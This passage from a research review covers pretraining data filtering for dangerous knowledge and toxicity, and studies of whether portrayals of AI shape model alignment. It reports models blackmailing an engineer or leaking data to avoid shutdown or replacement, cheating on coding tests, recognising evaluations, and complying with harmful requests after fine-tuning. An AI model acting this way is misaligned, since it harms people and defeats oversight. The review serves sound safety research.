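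Computing costs also don't include the cost of data. O'Brien and colleagues note that making the WMDP questions and datasets cost more than 200,000 dollars, and they expect good training text on truly dangerous subjects to be harder to get. Protein sequences are mostly public, so this obstacle hardly exists for the models that Maiwald and colleagues studied. The effect of filtering is likely to last longest where the missing knowledge is scarce and takes an expert to assemble. *Deep Ignorance* similarly claims only that filtering should hold off people who lack data, not people who have any good text.

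The studies also disagree about larger models. Rathi and Radford found that a larger model needs a smaller share of its original training tokens to catch up, while Maiwald and colleagues found the opposite. Differences in experimental setup may explain some of this. Rathi and Radford gave larger models more pretraining text, so a given amount of later training was a smaller share of the total, whereas Maiwald and colleagues gave models of every size the same 315 billion tokens.

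### Researchers who need the knowledge

The main objection to filtering is that the same knowledge has good uses. People who make vaccines need virology, and people who defend computer networks need to know how attacks work. The more thoroughly a filter removes these subjects from the training data, the less the model can help these people.

One response is to keep two versions of a model, a filtered one for the public and a complete one for vetted users. The simplest way is to train each version from scratch, which multiplies the cost of pretraining. Rathi and Radford suggest that a developer could instead train the filtered model on the missing text, since they found that filtering has most of its effect early in training. But this suggestion is in tension with the claim that the knowledge is hard to put back. Retraining can be easy for the developer and hard for everyone else only if the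 developer has data or compute that they lack.

O'Brien and colleagues propose using one filtered model for everyone and giving trusted users access to a database of the missing knowledge. This relies on the model's ability to use text it is given, which also weakens filtering as a safeguard. The developer must run the model on its own computers and control access to the database, so the approach doesn't work for open-weight models.

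### Confining knowledge to removable parameters

Another reply is to let the model learn the dangerous subject but confine the knowledge to a small set of parameters that the developer can switch off. Shilov and colleagues did this with biology. They reserved a small part of each layer of the model, including 64 of its 4,096 hidden units, and trained the model as follows:

1. When the model reads a text labelled as biology, the training software updates only the reserved parameters.
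2. When it reads a text that is clearly not biology, the software switches the reserved parameters off, so that the model learns to work without them.
3. When a text has no clear label, the software trains all the parameters normally.
4. After training, the developer sets the reserved parameters to zero to make the public version, and can keep a complete copy for vetted users.

The method tolerates missing labels better than filtering does. Once the reserved parameters specialise in biology, unlabelled biology text changes them more than it changes the rest of the model. Shilov and colleagues measured this in a model trained on children's stories in English and Spanish, where Spanish was the subject to remove. They left 144 million Spanish tokens unlabelled. After removal, the model was about as good at Spanish as an ordinary model trained on fewer than 1 million Spanish tokens. If a filter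 had missed those 144 million tokens, the model would have trained on all of them.

After the developers removed the reserved parameters, the biology model resisted relearning about as well as a model trained on strictly filtered data, and needed 92 million tokens of further training to catch up. The method slowed general learning by about 5% or 6%.

Roland and colleagues extended the idea to several subjects at once. Their method, GRAM, adds small modules to each layer of the model, one for each subject. In a model with modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, the output of a layer is

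*output* = *core*(*x*) + *m*₁ · *virology*(*x*) + *m*₂ · *cybersecurity*(*x*) + *m*₃ · *nuclear*(*x*) + *m*₄ · *Lisp*(*x*)

Here *x* is the input to the layer, and each *m* is 1 if the module is on and 0 if it is off. Four modules give 16 combinations, so a virologist could have a version with virology but without nuclear physics. When the model trains on virology text, the training software always updates the virology module but only sometimes updates the shared parameters. In effect, this lets the developer choose how much virology the shared parameters can learn.

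Roland and colleagues compared models by their compute ratio, the fraction of its training compute that an ordinary model trained on everything would need to reach the same loss. A ratio of 1 means the model does as well as the ordinary one, and a lower ratio means it knows less. With 800 million parameters and complete labels, GRAM came close to separately filtered models, both on the subjects it kept and on those it switched off. It needed one training run instead of the five needed for filtering. When only half the data had labels, the ratio on switched-off subjects was 0.60 for GRAM and 0.85 for filtering.

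Switching off knowledge was also about as hard to undo with further training as filtering was. That test used only about half a million tokens, so it is much weaker than the one in *Deep Ignorance*. All these experiments measured loss on text rather than dangerous abilities, and they used models with at most 5 billion parameters. Roland and colleagues don't know whether post-training would blur the boundary between the modules and the rest of the model.

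A developer that uses removable parameters must also protect the complete model. It can delete the dangerous modules before releasing an open-weight model, but anyone who steals the complete version gets those modules too. Roland and colleagues also expect that no method will cleanly separate a dangerous capability from a useful one if the two overlap heavily. In such cases, only users who pass vetting get the useful capability, because it comes with the dangerous one.

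## Offensive and harmful language

Developers also filter text for toxicity, a term they use for insults, threats, obscenity and attacks on groups. *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* (Korbak, Shi and colleagues, 2023) adopts a common definition of toxicity, a "rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable comment" that is likely to make someone leave a discussion. Toxicity in this sense depends on how something is said rather than what information it contains, so a polite guide to growing a pathogen is dangerous but not toxic.

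### What toxicity classifiers measure

Two of the studies below use Perspective API, a classifier from the Google unit Jigsaw. It learned from online forum comments to predict whether people would mark a text as containing profanity, insults, threats or negative remarks about someone's identity, and it gives any text a score from 0 to 1. Its documentation recommends thresholds from 0.3 to 0.9, depending on the purpose. Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023), in *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, consider it far more accurate than word lists. They note that it flags some neutral text, reflects the values of the people who labelled its data, and may change over time, which makes old results hard to reproduce.

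A toxicity score depends on a text's words, so it can be a poor guide to the text's purpose. The texts and likely scores below are invented.

| Text | Likely score | What a model could learn |
|---|---|---|
| A history of a genocide that quotes the killers' propaganda | High in the quotations | What happened, and how propaganda prepared people for it |
| A news report quoting a politician's slur | Medium or high | That the word is an insult, and why people objected |
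| A manual that trains moderators to spot hate speech | High throughout | How to recognise hate speech, including coded forms |
| A polite essay calling an ethnic group inferior | Low | How to express contempt without rude words |

The first three authors report offensive language without endorsing it, but a filter that scores whole documents could easily delete their work. The moderators' manual is the hardest case because moderators learn from the offensive sentences themselves. A developer could cut the quotations from the history and still keep most of its value.

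A single text can contain both offensive language and harmful information. For example, a guide to harassing someone may be abusive and also explain how to find a home address. Some developers therefore score text for "harmfulness", which covers hate speech as well as fraud, hacking and violence. Results for this broader category may not hold for toxic language alone.

### What removal achieves and what it costs

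The argument for removing offensive text is that a base model imitates its training data, including any abuse in it. Korbak and colleagues note that even the best filters on a finished model's output miss a lot of undesirable text, and that large models are slow to forget what they have learned. It seems simpler not to teach them abuse. C4's developers filtered out offensive text with a word list, although such lists also remove text by and about minority groups. DeepMind used Google's SafeSearch filter for Gopher.

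Longpre and colleagues tested the effects of filtering in 2023. They trained 28 models with 1.5 billion parameters on different versions of C4 and the Pile, a collection of 22 text sources. For the toxicity tests on C4, they started without its word-list filter and removed documents by their Perspective scores. They then tested the models in three ways:

- For toxic generation, each model continued a set of prompts many times, and Perspective scored the results.
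- For recognition, the researchers trained each model further to tell toxic statements from harmless ones, using three public datasets.
- For general ability, they used question-answering tests on a wide range of subjects.

The table shows the percentage change from the model trained on all the documents.

| Documents removed | Share kept | Toxic generation | Recognising toxicity | Answering questions |
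|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score above 0.9 | 95% | −9.0 | −0.9 | −0.7 |
| Score above 0.7 | 86% | −23.8 | −1.6 | −1.2 |
| Score above 0.5 | 76% | −35.0 | −1.8 | −2.0 |
| Score above 0.3 | 61% | −52.1 | −5.2 | −2.7 |
| Any word on C4's list | 79% | −25.6 | −1.8 | – |
| Score below 0.06 (the least toxic) | 92% | +15.6 | +1.4 | +1.7 |

The strictest filter halved toxic generation but also made the model worse at recognising toxicity. Removing the least toxic documents instead increased toxic generation and improved recognition. Recognition matters because websites use language models to find hate speech, and a chatbot has to recognise an insult to avoid writing one.

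Most of the decline in recognizing harmful language came from DynaHate, a dataset of statements designed to be hard for classifiers. The strictest filter lowered the score on DynaHate's final round from 84.2 to 75.6, where guessing scores 50. On ToxiGen, a set of subtle statements about minorities, the score fell only from 91.1 to 90.2. The effects of the milder filters are too small to be certain, because on one dataset the paper lists two scores for training on unfiltered C4, 91.2 and 93.1, a gap larger than most of the changes in the table.

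The generation results have a different weakness, because Longpre and colleagues used Perspective both to choose which documents to remove and to score the output. Their test would therefore miss any polite contempt that Perspective doesn't detect. They also concede that the models may have answered questions less well simply because they were trained on less text.

Filtering C4 for quality made the models more toxic. The researchers used a classifier that favours text resembling Wikipedia, books and a few chosen websites. Removing the 9% of documents with the worst scores improved question answering by 2.5% and raised toxic generation by 7.3%. Books may be part of the reason, since those in the Pile had high quality scores but also the most profane and sexual content. However, removing the best-scoring documents also raised toxic generation, by 9.7%, which the researchers could not explain.

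Longpre and colleagues advise developers to give priority during pretraining to a model's ability to recognize toxic language, because later methods can curb toxic output. Their models were small, and they tested this ability only after training the models further. The soundness of their advice depends on how well those later methods work.

### Adding toxic text on purpose

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, tested whether a model that has read more toxic text is easier to make polite. They start from the idea that a model represents a concept as a direction in its internal activity. The model has more concepts than dimensions, so the directions overlap. They define the entanglement of concept *i* as

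*Eᵢ* = the largest value of |*vᵢ* · *vⱼ*| over all other concepts *j*

Each *v* is a direction of length 1. A concept's entanglement is 0 if its direction is at right angles to all the others and 1 if it lies along the same line as another. Three concepts spread evenly in a plane each have an entanglement of 0.5. When a developer pushes the model's activity away from a heavily entangled concept, other concepts shift too, and the model gets worse at unrelated tasks.

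In a toy model with 12 concepts and four dimensions, concepts that were rare in training were more entangled than the rest. They became less entangled as the researchers added examples of them. Toxicity might be one of these rare concepts in a cleaned corpus.

To test this, the researchers trained 1-billion-parameter models on a fixed amount of C4, about 20 billion tokens. They added posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abuse, so that these made up 0% to 25% of the data, in steps of five percentage points. For each of a model's 384 attention heads, the components that carry information between tokens, they then trained a simple classifier to tell toxic from harmless text based on the head's activity. Average accuracy was only about one percentage point higher with 25% 4chan data than with none, but more of the classifiers reached high accuracy.

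Those heads matter for steering, a method that pushes the activity of selected heads away from the toxic direction while the model writes. The researchers steered 30 heads and used Perspective to score the output from 0 to 100. The table shows the scores on two prompt sets, ToxiGen and RealToxicityPrompts, and the model's loss on ordinary web text.

| Training data | Steering | Toxicity, ToxiGen | Toxicity, RealToxicityPrompts | Loss |
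|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4 only | None | 41.4 | 31.2 | 2.60 |
| C4 only | Weak | 36.3 | 24.8 | 2.63 |
| C4 only | Strong | 19.8 | 13.3 | 2.88 |
| 10% 4chan | None | 49.5 | 46.1 | 2.62 |
| 10% 4chan | Weak | 16.3 | 20.1 | 2.65 |
| 10% 4chan | Medium | 8.2 | 14.3 | 2.85 |
| 10% 4chan | Strong | 2.6 | 7.1 | 3.23 |

Without steering, the 4chan model was more toxic than the C4 model. With weak steering, it was less toxic on ToxiGen than the C4 model with strong steering, and its loss hardly rose. The advantage was smaller on RealToxicityPrompts, where the 4chan model with medium steering and the C4 model with strong steering had similar toxicity and loss. Strong steering badly damaged the 4chan model, raising its loss from 2.62 to 3.23, which means that it gave the correct next token, on average, about 54% of its former probability.

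With steering, toxicity fell as the share of 4chan data rose to 10%, then increased at higher shares but stayed below that of the steered C4 model. Training on pairs of better and worse answers produced a similar pattern, with ToxiGen scores of 38.9 without 4chan data, 27.5 at 10%, 26.9 at 15% and 29.3 at 20%. With training on good answers alone, adding 4chan data made little difference, as the score was 39.3 without it and 37.6 at 10%. The benefit of including 4chan data therefore depends heavily on how the developer suppresses toxicity afterwards.

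Li, Chen and colleagues arrived at the 10% figure using a small model and little text, and they say developers must find the right share for other models by experiment. Their "clean" data, C4, also contained some hate speech, which earlier researchers had found even after filtering. Developers of open-weight models have a further reason for caution, because anyone who downloads such a model can run it without steering. Without steering, the model trained partly on 4chan was much more toxic than the one trained on C4 alone.

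### Labelling toxic text

Developers can also keep toxic text and label it, so that the model learns from it without imitating it by default. Korbak and colleagues did this in 2023 with control tokens, special tokens that tell a model what kind of text follows:

1. A program splits each document into sentences, and a toxicity classifier called Detoxify scores each one.
2. The program puts a "good" token before each sentence that passes a threshold and a "bad" token before each of the others.
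3. The model trains on all the text in the usual way, including the control tokens.
4. When the model is in use, the developer starts its output with the "good" token.

An ordinary model learns the overall probability of a sentence *s*, which combines two kinds of text:

P(*s*) = P(good) × P(*s* | good) + P(bad) × P(*s* | bad)

The control tokens let the model learn the two conditional probabilities separately, and the developer then uses only the "good" one to generate text. The model still learns vocabulary, grammar and facts from rude sentences.

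Labelling the training text for toxicity lowered the average toxicity score of the output from 0.0141 to 0.0011 in models with 124 million parameters trained on 3.3 billion tokens. Of the five methods tested, including filtering, it gave the best balance between low toxicity and predictions close to those of GPT-3. Adding the labels only near the end of training was much less effective. The models were tiny even by 2023 standards, and Detoxify supplied both the labels and the final scores.

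Li, Chen and colleagues tried a related method that labels text as toxic or non-toxic in plain words. It lowered toxicity to 19.0 on ToxiGen but only to 30.1 on RealToxicityPrompts, barely below the ordinary C4 model's 31.2. Labels may therefore work for some kinds of prompt but not others.

### The four parts of Safety Pretraining

Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Pretraining*, combined labelling with rewriting and newly written text. They trained a model called SafeLM, with 1.7 billion parameters, on data they prepared in four steps:

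1. **Score.** GPT-4o-mini graded a sample of web pages for harm from 0 to 5. Two smaller models then scored the rest, and the researchers used the higher of the two scores so as to miss as little harmful text as possible.
2. **Rewrite.** For pages scoring 1 to 3, another model wrote new versions that kept the information and explained why it was sensitive. The versions took forms such as podcasts and classroom lectures.
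3. **Add refusals.** The researchers turned pages scoring 4 or 5 into conversations in which someone makes a harmful request and the other person politely refuses and explains why. They also turned these conversations into articles with a moral lesson.
4. **Tag.** They inserted a special token at random places in harmful text, at about 5% of positions. When the finished model writes, a program keeps several possible continuations, discards the half in which the tag is most likely to come next, and continues with the most probable of the others.

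The researchers measured attack success, the share of harmful requests that a model complied with. After ordinary safety training, this share was below 2% for the models they compared. They then trained the models further on school mathematics problems, which are unrelated to safety, and retested them.

| Pretraining data | Attack success after mathematics training |
|---|---|
| All web text, unchanged | 38.8% |
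| Only pages with a score of 0 | 43.8% |
| The same, plus rewritten pages | 33.6% |
| The same, plus refusals | 25.1% |
| The same, plus moral lessons | 23.0% |
| All of these, with tags guiding the output | 8.3% |

Maini and colleagues found that scoring pages and deleting the harmful ones made the model less safe. They then added four parts to the training data in a fixed order. Rewritten pages lowered the attack success rate by 10.2 percentage points, refusals lowered it by another 8.5, moral lessons by 2.1, and the tags by 14.7. The gain from each part may depend on the parts added before it. Their text describes moral lessons as the largest gain and gives the resulting attack success rate as 20.0%, but their chart shows 23.0%. Refusals lowered the rate more than moral lessons did on either figure.

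Tagging worked only when it began in pretraining. When the researchers introduced the tags during post-training, about 30% of attacks succeeded after the mathematics training. Sam and colleagues later found that tag-guided output was safest when tagging started at the beginning. Those models also separated harmful from safe text most clearly in their internal activity, which fits the finding from the 4chan experiment that a clearer representation makes steering easier. However, models that started earlier also saw more tagged text. Users of an open-weight model can switch off tag guidance, just as they can switch off steering.

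Rewriting can lose information. One of the original pages described a postcard of the 1920 lynchings in Duluth, Minnesota, and noted that such postcards were popular souvenirs. In the new version, a child asks a parent about the picture, and the parent explains that lynching was a painful part of history connected to racism. The excerpt that Maini and colleagues print mentions neither the town nor the year. The model may learn the right attitude from such a text, but a historian would prefer the original. On standard tests of general ability, SafeLM did about as well as a model trained on ordinary web text, but such tests would hardly detect the loss of details like these.

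*Detoxification for LLM* (2026) describes a rewriting method that stays closer to the source, which should preserve more of its meaning. A large model rewrites a toxic passage while a small model trained on toxic text indicates which words to avoid. But if the rewrite contains neither the offensive words nor an explanation of them, a model trained on the rewrite may be no better at recognising toxicity than if the developer had deleted the passage.

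### Why filtering may work better for facts than for conduct

In *Deep Ignorance*, filtering out biology papers left a model without certain knowledge, even after much further training. But in *Safety Pretraining*, a model became more willing to help with harmful requests when harmful web pages were filtered out. Maini and colleagues attribute their result to a model's need for some exposure to harmful text to learn how to respond to it. This explanation is incomplete because it doesn't explain why filtering worked for biology.

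O'Brien and colleagues suggest the difference lies in what the model has to learn. Scientific facts are precise and come from a small share of the documents, so a model that never reads those documents can't easily work out the facts. Being rude or complying with a request takes no precise knowledge, so a model can pick up the necessary words and habits from almost any text, and a short prompt or a little training may be enough to bring out the behaviour.

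They tested part of this idea on two of Maini and colleagues' models. The filtered model was only slightly harder to retrain to comply with harmful requests, and much easier to make comply by filling the prompt with examples of compliance. This supports the hypothesis, but O'Brien and colleagues warn that results from such small models may not apply to large ones.

The word "conduct" in the hypothesis also needs some care. Filtering clearly reduced toxic speech in the base models that Longpre and colleagues trained. The failures appeared in tests of whether models refused harmful requests, and many of those requests had nothing to do with offensive language. The loss of recognition also extends beyond conduct to factual material. In the earlier experiment on medical text, the model trained without medical documents had trouble telling health questions from ordinary ones.

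Researchers could test the hypothesis directly by filtering the same corpus in two ways, training one model without a scientific subject and another without an equal amount of abusive text. They could then count how many tokens of the missing material each needs to catch up with an unfiltered model. If the hypothesis is right, the model trained without abuse should catch up much sooner. They could also filter out coded insults that only the members of one forum understand. Using these insults is conduct, but it takes precise knowledge found in few documents, so the hypothesis predicts that filtering would work. If a model relearned them as quickly as ordinary abuse, precision would not explain the difference between facts and conduct.

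## Text that portrays AI systems

Training corpora contain novels in which computers turn on their crews, news reports about chatbots, and research papers on how future AI systems might deceive their developers. A model learns from these texts how AIs tend to behave, and its developers later tell it that it is an AI. Self-fulfilling misalignment is the hypothesis that a model trained on many descriptions of misaligned AIs might therefore act like one. A misaligned system pursues aims its developers did not intend, for example by lying to them or resisting shutdown.

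*The case for removing AI alignment and ML from the training dataset* (2023) proposed leaving out machine-learning papers and forums such as LessWrong, where people discuss AI risk. The concern was mainly that a model that knew how it worked and how researchers detect misbehaviour might evade detection. Alexander Turner, a researcher at Google DeepMind, was more concerned that predictions of bad AI behaviour could help cause it. He made this argument in *Self-fulfilling misalignment data might be poisoning our AI* (2025) and called for experiments. He later said in Transformer's *Why AI reading science fiction could be a problem* that the idea was still "pretty hypothetical" but that the mechanism was likely real. He pointed out that many failures of real models closely match ones that people had already described online. That is weak evidence on its own, because the writers may simply have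 predicted correctly.

### The persona selection account

*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) explains how portrayals of AI in training data could affect a model's behaviour. To predict the next line of a story, a model has to represent what the speaker wants, knows and is like. The paper calls the characters a model can represent personas. Developers get a chatbot by having the model continue a dialogue between a user and a character called the Assistant. On this account, post-training adjusts the Assistant's traits, but mostly by selecting among personas that the model learned in pretraining. Since the Assistant is an AI, the AI characters in the pretraining data are obvious candidates for its persona.

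In this account, a reply is a mixture of what different personas would say, each weighted by its probability. Pretraining sets the starting probabilities, and later training changes them. In an invented example, 30% of the AI characters in a corpus are schemers, who are polite until they see an advantage, and the rest are honest. An honest AI answers a routine question politely 99% of the time and a schemer 90% of the time. Ten demonstrations of polite answers lower the probability that the Assistant is a schemer only from 30% to 14%, because a schemer would probably have given the same answers. If an honest AI refrains from blackmailing someone when it has the chance 99% of the time and a schemer 20% of the time, a single demonstration of refraining lowers the probability from 30% to 8%. Training doesn't carry out this calculation, but Marks and colleagues expect it to have similar effects.

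Researchers asked Claude Opus 4 how it differed from other assistants, and wrote the opening of its reasoning for it, about not revealing a secret goal. The model continued that the goal was making paperclips, a stock example in writing about AI takeover that nothing in its post-training is likely to have rewarded. This shows what the model draws on when prompted for a secret goal, but not that it has one. The researchers also cite an experiment by Berglund and colleagues that bears more directly on the hypothesis. Berglund and colleagues trained a model on statements saying that an assistant called Pangolin answers in German. When told to act as Pangolin, the model answered in German, although its training included no examples of Pangolin doing so.

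Marks and colleagues are unsure how much of an assistant's behaviour the account explains. Anthropic's short summary of their post, *The persona selection model*, adds that models may become less like characters from their corpus as post-training grows longer and more intensive.

### Four models with different portrayals of AI

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tested the hypothesis by training four models from scratch. Each had 6.9 billion parameters and trained on 500 billion tokens of web text, followed by 50 billion tokens of midtraining. The models differed only in what they read about AI:

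- The unfiltered model trained on the text as it was.
- For the filtered model, a word list removed text about AI in general and text about sinister non-human minds, such as the computer HAL 9000 in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. The list flagged 9.3% of the pretraining data, which the researchers replaced with repeats of other documents.
- The third model trained on unfiltered text plus synthetic documents about AIs that behave badly. These made up about 1% of its tokens.
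- The fourth model trained on unfiltered text plus the same amount of synthetic text about AIs that behave well.

To test the models, the researchers had Claude Opus 4.5 write 4,174 questions based on writing about AI safety. Each question describes a situation and offers an aligned and a misaligned action. In one, an AI designing its successor can make it loyal to the developers' stated goals or to its own. Most of the questions came from articles and podcasts. For each of these, other models wrote about 2,800 documents of each kind in which an AI faces a similar choice, in forms such as news reports, lecture transcripts and film summaries. The remaining 1,503 questions came from a textbook and had no matching documents. The table shows how often the base models chose the misaligned action.

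| Training data | Questions with matching documents | Held-out textbook questions |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% |
| Filtered | 31% | 22% |
| Unfiltered, plus documents about bad AIs | 51% | 40% |
| Unfiltered, plus documents about good AIs | 9% | 6% |

Adding good portrayals of AI did much more than removing text about AI, and doing both worked about as well as adding alone. Tice and colleagues suggest that adding worked better because many of the good documents describe an AI that considers a harmful action and decides against it, while the filtered training data contained almost no examples of an AI facing such a choice. In *Safety Pretraining*, too, adding refusals to the corpus worked better than only deleting harmful pages.

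The evidence that bad portrayals do harm is weaker. Guessing between two options gives 50%, so the documents about bad AIs moved the model from slightly better than chance to about chance. They made no difference on the held-out questions. The filtered model's results are stronger evidence that ordinary text about AI has a bad effect. But the word list removed neutral and favourable text along with the sinister stories, so the experiment can't show which of them mattered.

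All four models then went through the same post-training, on about 2 million example conversations and 270,000 pairs of better and worse answers. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the unfiltered model still chose the misaligned action 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the model trained on good portrayals. The model trained on bad portrayals now did better than the unfiltered one. Tice and colleagues think that early exposure to bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier to target in post-training, as in the experiment that added 4chan posts to a corpus.

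The researchers also tried adding the good documents only in the last 1% of base training. After post-training, these models chose the misaligned action 15.2% of the time, compared with 13.2% for models trained on ten times as many of the documents throughout. A developer could therefore train an existing base model on such documents. Adding the documents lowered the average score on seven general tests of ability from 49% to between 45% and 47%. The score on PIQA fell from 66% to 55% when the documents appeared throughout training.

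Each condition had only one model because training several would have cost too much, so nobody knows how much the results would vary by chance. In the tests, a model picks one of two written options, and that choice is much easier to influence than what the model does over a long task. The textbook questions had no matching documents, but they had the same author and format as the questions that did, and much of the same subject.

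### OpenAI's replication

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, published in March 2026, tests the same method on a stronger model with much more post-training. OpenAI made three versions of a base model about the size of o4-mini, one of its 2025 reasoning models. It trained the first on 230,000 of the documents about good AIs (about 340 million tokens), the second on the same number about bad AIs, and the third on neither. It then trained all three on worked examples and on mathematics, coding and reasoning tasks with rewards for correct answers. OpenAI left out safety training because it could have hidden the effect of the documents.

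Of the three versions, the one trained on good portrayals did best on the questions from *Alignment Pretraining* and the one trained on bad portrayals did worst, as expected. The gaps were smaller than in the original study, and smaller still on the textbook questions.

OpenAI then used seven chat tests, including one built from real ChatGPT conversations that tend to bring out deception. On five of them, whether the documents had described good or bad AIs made little difference. The version trained on good portrayals did better on a blackmail test, and the other did better on a test of concern for human well-being. On all seven, both did at least as well as the version trained without such documents. In agent tests, which gave the models chances to break rules secretly or to cheat on impossible coding tasks, the three versions had similar average scores.

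The documents therefore had some effect in chat, but the behaviour they portrayed hardly mattered. Persona selection does not easily explain this, since it predicts that stories about bad AIs should make the Assistant worse. OpenAI suggests that documents of either kind make questions of alignment more salient to the model, so that it learns good behaviour more easily in later training. The post-training result for bad portrayals in *Alignment Pretraining* also fits this explanation. OpenAI also raises the possibility that the documents may make models better at recognising tests, which would raise their scores without improving their behaviour in real use.

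### Stories and principles for Claude

Anthropic has reported larger effects. In a test published in 2025, AI models from several companies, including Anthropic's Claude 4 models, sometimes blackmailed an engineer in a fictional company to avoid being shut down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) considered three possible causes: post-training might have rewarded such behaviour directly, the behaviour might have been a side effect of training for other abilities, or safety training might have left a gap, so that the model fell back on what it had learned in pretraining about how AIs act. They now think the gap was largely responsible. Nearly all of Claude 4's safety training had consisted of ordinary chat, while in the test the model acted on its own with software tools.

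One experiment supports the idea that the model fell back on pretraining. In a version of the test about sabotaging research, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved much more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. Safety training seems to have tied the model's good conduct partly to the name Claude.

Kutasov and colleagues write only that the model "most likely" learned its expectations from science fiction, and they did not train a model without it. They tested whether better stories help, which they can do even if worse stories were not the cause. Press coverage simplified this claim. Leistner (2026), in *Anthropic says ‘evil AI’ stories were responsible for Claude’s blackmail attempts*, reported that Anthropic thought it had found the cause in fiction on the internet.

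Researchers first trained a base model on 14 million tokens of stories about AIs that follow Claude's constitution, the document that describes the values and character Anthropic wants Claude to have. The model misbehaved significantly less often, although none of the stories was about blackmail. A larger collection, which combined stories with documents discussing the constitution, lowered the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. In a separate comparison, adding about 12,000 stories to the constitutional documents reduced blackmail and similar misconduct by a factor of 1.3 to 3. These stories showed AIs keeping calm in difficult conversations, setting boundaries and handling self-criticism. The researchers don't know whether this psychological content was necessary or whether any stories about kind AIs would have had the same effect.

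Stories only partly explain the good results of Anthropic's newer models. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 0% on this family of tests after several changes to its training, including the addition of conversations in which Claude advises people facing ethical dilemmas. In experiments with Claude Sonnet 4, training on just 3 million tokens of such advice lowered the average rate of misconduct to about 1%, which the post's introduction gives as zero.

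### Teaching a model the reasons for its training

In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) studied whether training a model on documents can change what it learns from later examples. A model spec is a document that describes how a model should behave. The researchers trained models on synthetic documents about a spec, then on demonstrations of the behaviour it describes.

In a small-scale test, two copies of an 8-billion-parameter model learned from the same conversations, in which an assistant stated preferences such as cream cheese over Brie. One copy had first trained on documents that attributed these preferences to a commitment to affordable products, and the other on documents that attributed them to a liking for American ones. The first copy went on to favour cheaper options in art and transport, and the second took more pro-American positions on politics and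 culture. The conversations were the same for both copies, so the difference must have come from the documents. This is good evidence that such documents do more than make a topic salient.

A more realistic test put models in charge of a company's email, where a model discovers that it may be replaced and can prevent this by leaking data or endangering an employee. Documents and demonstrations together lowered the rate of harmful actions from 68% to 5% in Qwen2.5-32B and from 54% to 7% in Qwen3-32B. Demonstrations with written reasoning, but without the documents, lowered it to 48% and 14%, respectively. Documents alone were much less effective than the combination. The spec for this experiment discussed self-preservation at length and drew on Buddhist ideas about impermanence, so the test resembled the documents more in subject than in form. The benefit of adding documents shrank in Qwen3-32B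 when the researchers used far more demonstrations with reasoning, because the rate then approached zero with or without the documents.

The researchers also found that a model trained on a spec with only a short list of rules sometimes reinterpreted a rule to justify a harmful action. In Qwen2.5-32B, explaining the values behind the rules lowered the rate of such misuse from 20% to 2%, while adding more detailed rules of the same total length lowered it only to 12%.

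In July 2026, a team based mainly in Oxford reported on constitutional midtraining, which applies a similar method to a larger model, Nvidia's 120-billion-parameter Nemotron 3 Super. The team used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to write 394 million tokens of documents about 40 values from Anthropic's constitution. They trained four versions of the model on documents from this collection, in different orders and with or without passages of explicit deliberation, and trained a control version on ordinary text. They tested each version after midtraining, after training on demonstrations, and after further training on school mathematics.

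At all three points, the versions trained on the documents blackmailed less often than the control, by 17.5 to 18.7 percentage points. Training on demonstrations raised the blackmail rate in every version, but the gap remained. After midtraining, the documents also made the models better at resisting pressure from a user, resolving conflicts between values and behaving the same way whether or not anyone was watching, but these advantages disappeared after training on demonstrations. The order of the documents and the deliberation made little lasting difference. The team did not use reinforcement learning and did not check whether the same content would have worked equally well as demonstrations.

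### A persona from the start of pretraining

Minder and colleagues added first-person comments to training documents. The comments read as if the future assistant were reacting to the document so far, and they follow a special token that also introduces the assistant's replies in post-training. They added only about 2.7 billion tokens to a corpus of 500 billion. Models trained with the comments from the start ranked truthfulness and justice highest among 16 values in moral dilemmas that the comments never addressed. The model that received comments only at the end and the models that received none ranked learning and creativity highest.

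The models with early comments made safer choices in the dilemmas only when the post-training answers expressed the same persona, and not when the researchers used ordinary answers to the same prompts. They call this connection between pretraining and post-training persona binding. To test whether the values came from pretraining, they removed every post-training example that cited a given article of their constitution. The model with early comments still cited that article about 21% as often as before, on average, while the model without comments never cited it.

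Further training on chemistry weakened the values of all the models, but those trained with early comments still did better than the others. Mixing in 5% of safety examples restored most of what was lost. In smaller models, third-person comments did little to help them follow the constitution, so the voice of the text may matter as well as its content.

### Why the results differ

The studies differ in several ways at once. The table compares what each one added and how it trained the model afterwards.

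| Study | Added text | Later training | Result on tests unlike the added text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tice and colleagues | 5.5 billion tokens about AIs making choices | Demonstrations and preferences | Not tested beyond questions of the same format |
| OpenAI | 340 million tokens of the same kind | Rewards for correct answers, no safety training | Good and bad portrayals mostly had the same effect |
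| Kutasov and colleagues | Stories and documents about Claude's constitution | Mostly general conversations | Blackmail fell from 65% to 19% |
| Li, Wichers and colleagues | 41 million tokens about a spec | Demonstrations that follow the spec | Harmful actions fell to 5% and 7% |
| Constitutional midtraining | 137 or 258 million tokens about a constitution | Demonstrations | Less blackmail, but other gains faded |
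| Minder and colleagues | 2.7 billion tokens of first-person comments | Demonstrations in the same voice | Safer choices in moral dilemmas |

The amount of text explains little of the difference in results, since 41 million tokens were enough for a large effect in *Model Spec Midtraining* and 340 million were not enough at OpenAI. The stage of training doesn't explain the difference between OpenAI's and Anthropic's results either, because both added their documents after pretraining. The stage may still matter for some traits. Documents added late in training worked nearly as well as early ones in *Alignment Pretraining*, but late comments did not change models' choices in Minder and colleagues' dilemmas.

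The choice of tests explains more of the difference between the studies' results. OpenAI's effect was strongest on questions that matched the documents and weakened as the tests became less similar to them. The studies largely agree on blackmail, however. OpenAI's model blackmailed least when trained on good portrayals, more when trained on bad ones, and most when trained without the documents. A developer who tested only for blackmail would think the method more reliable than would a developer who also tested for cheating on code.

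The kind of document probably matters too. OpenAI used stories about various AIs choosing between actions, while the documents in *Teaching Claude Why* and *Model Spec Midtraining* described the character a model should have and the reasons for it. The experiments with cheese and with rules suggest that such reasons affect how broadly a model applies what it learns. The two kinds of document differ only in degree, though, because those in *Alignment Pretraining* also explained why the AI had rejected the other action.

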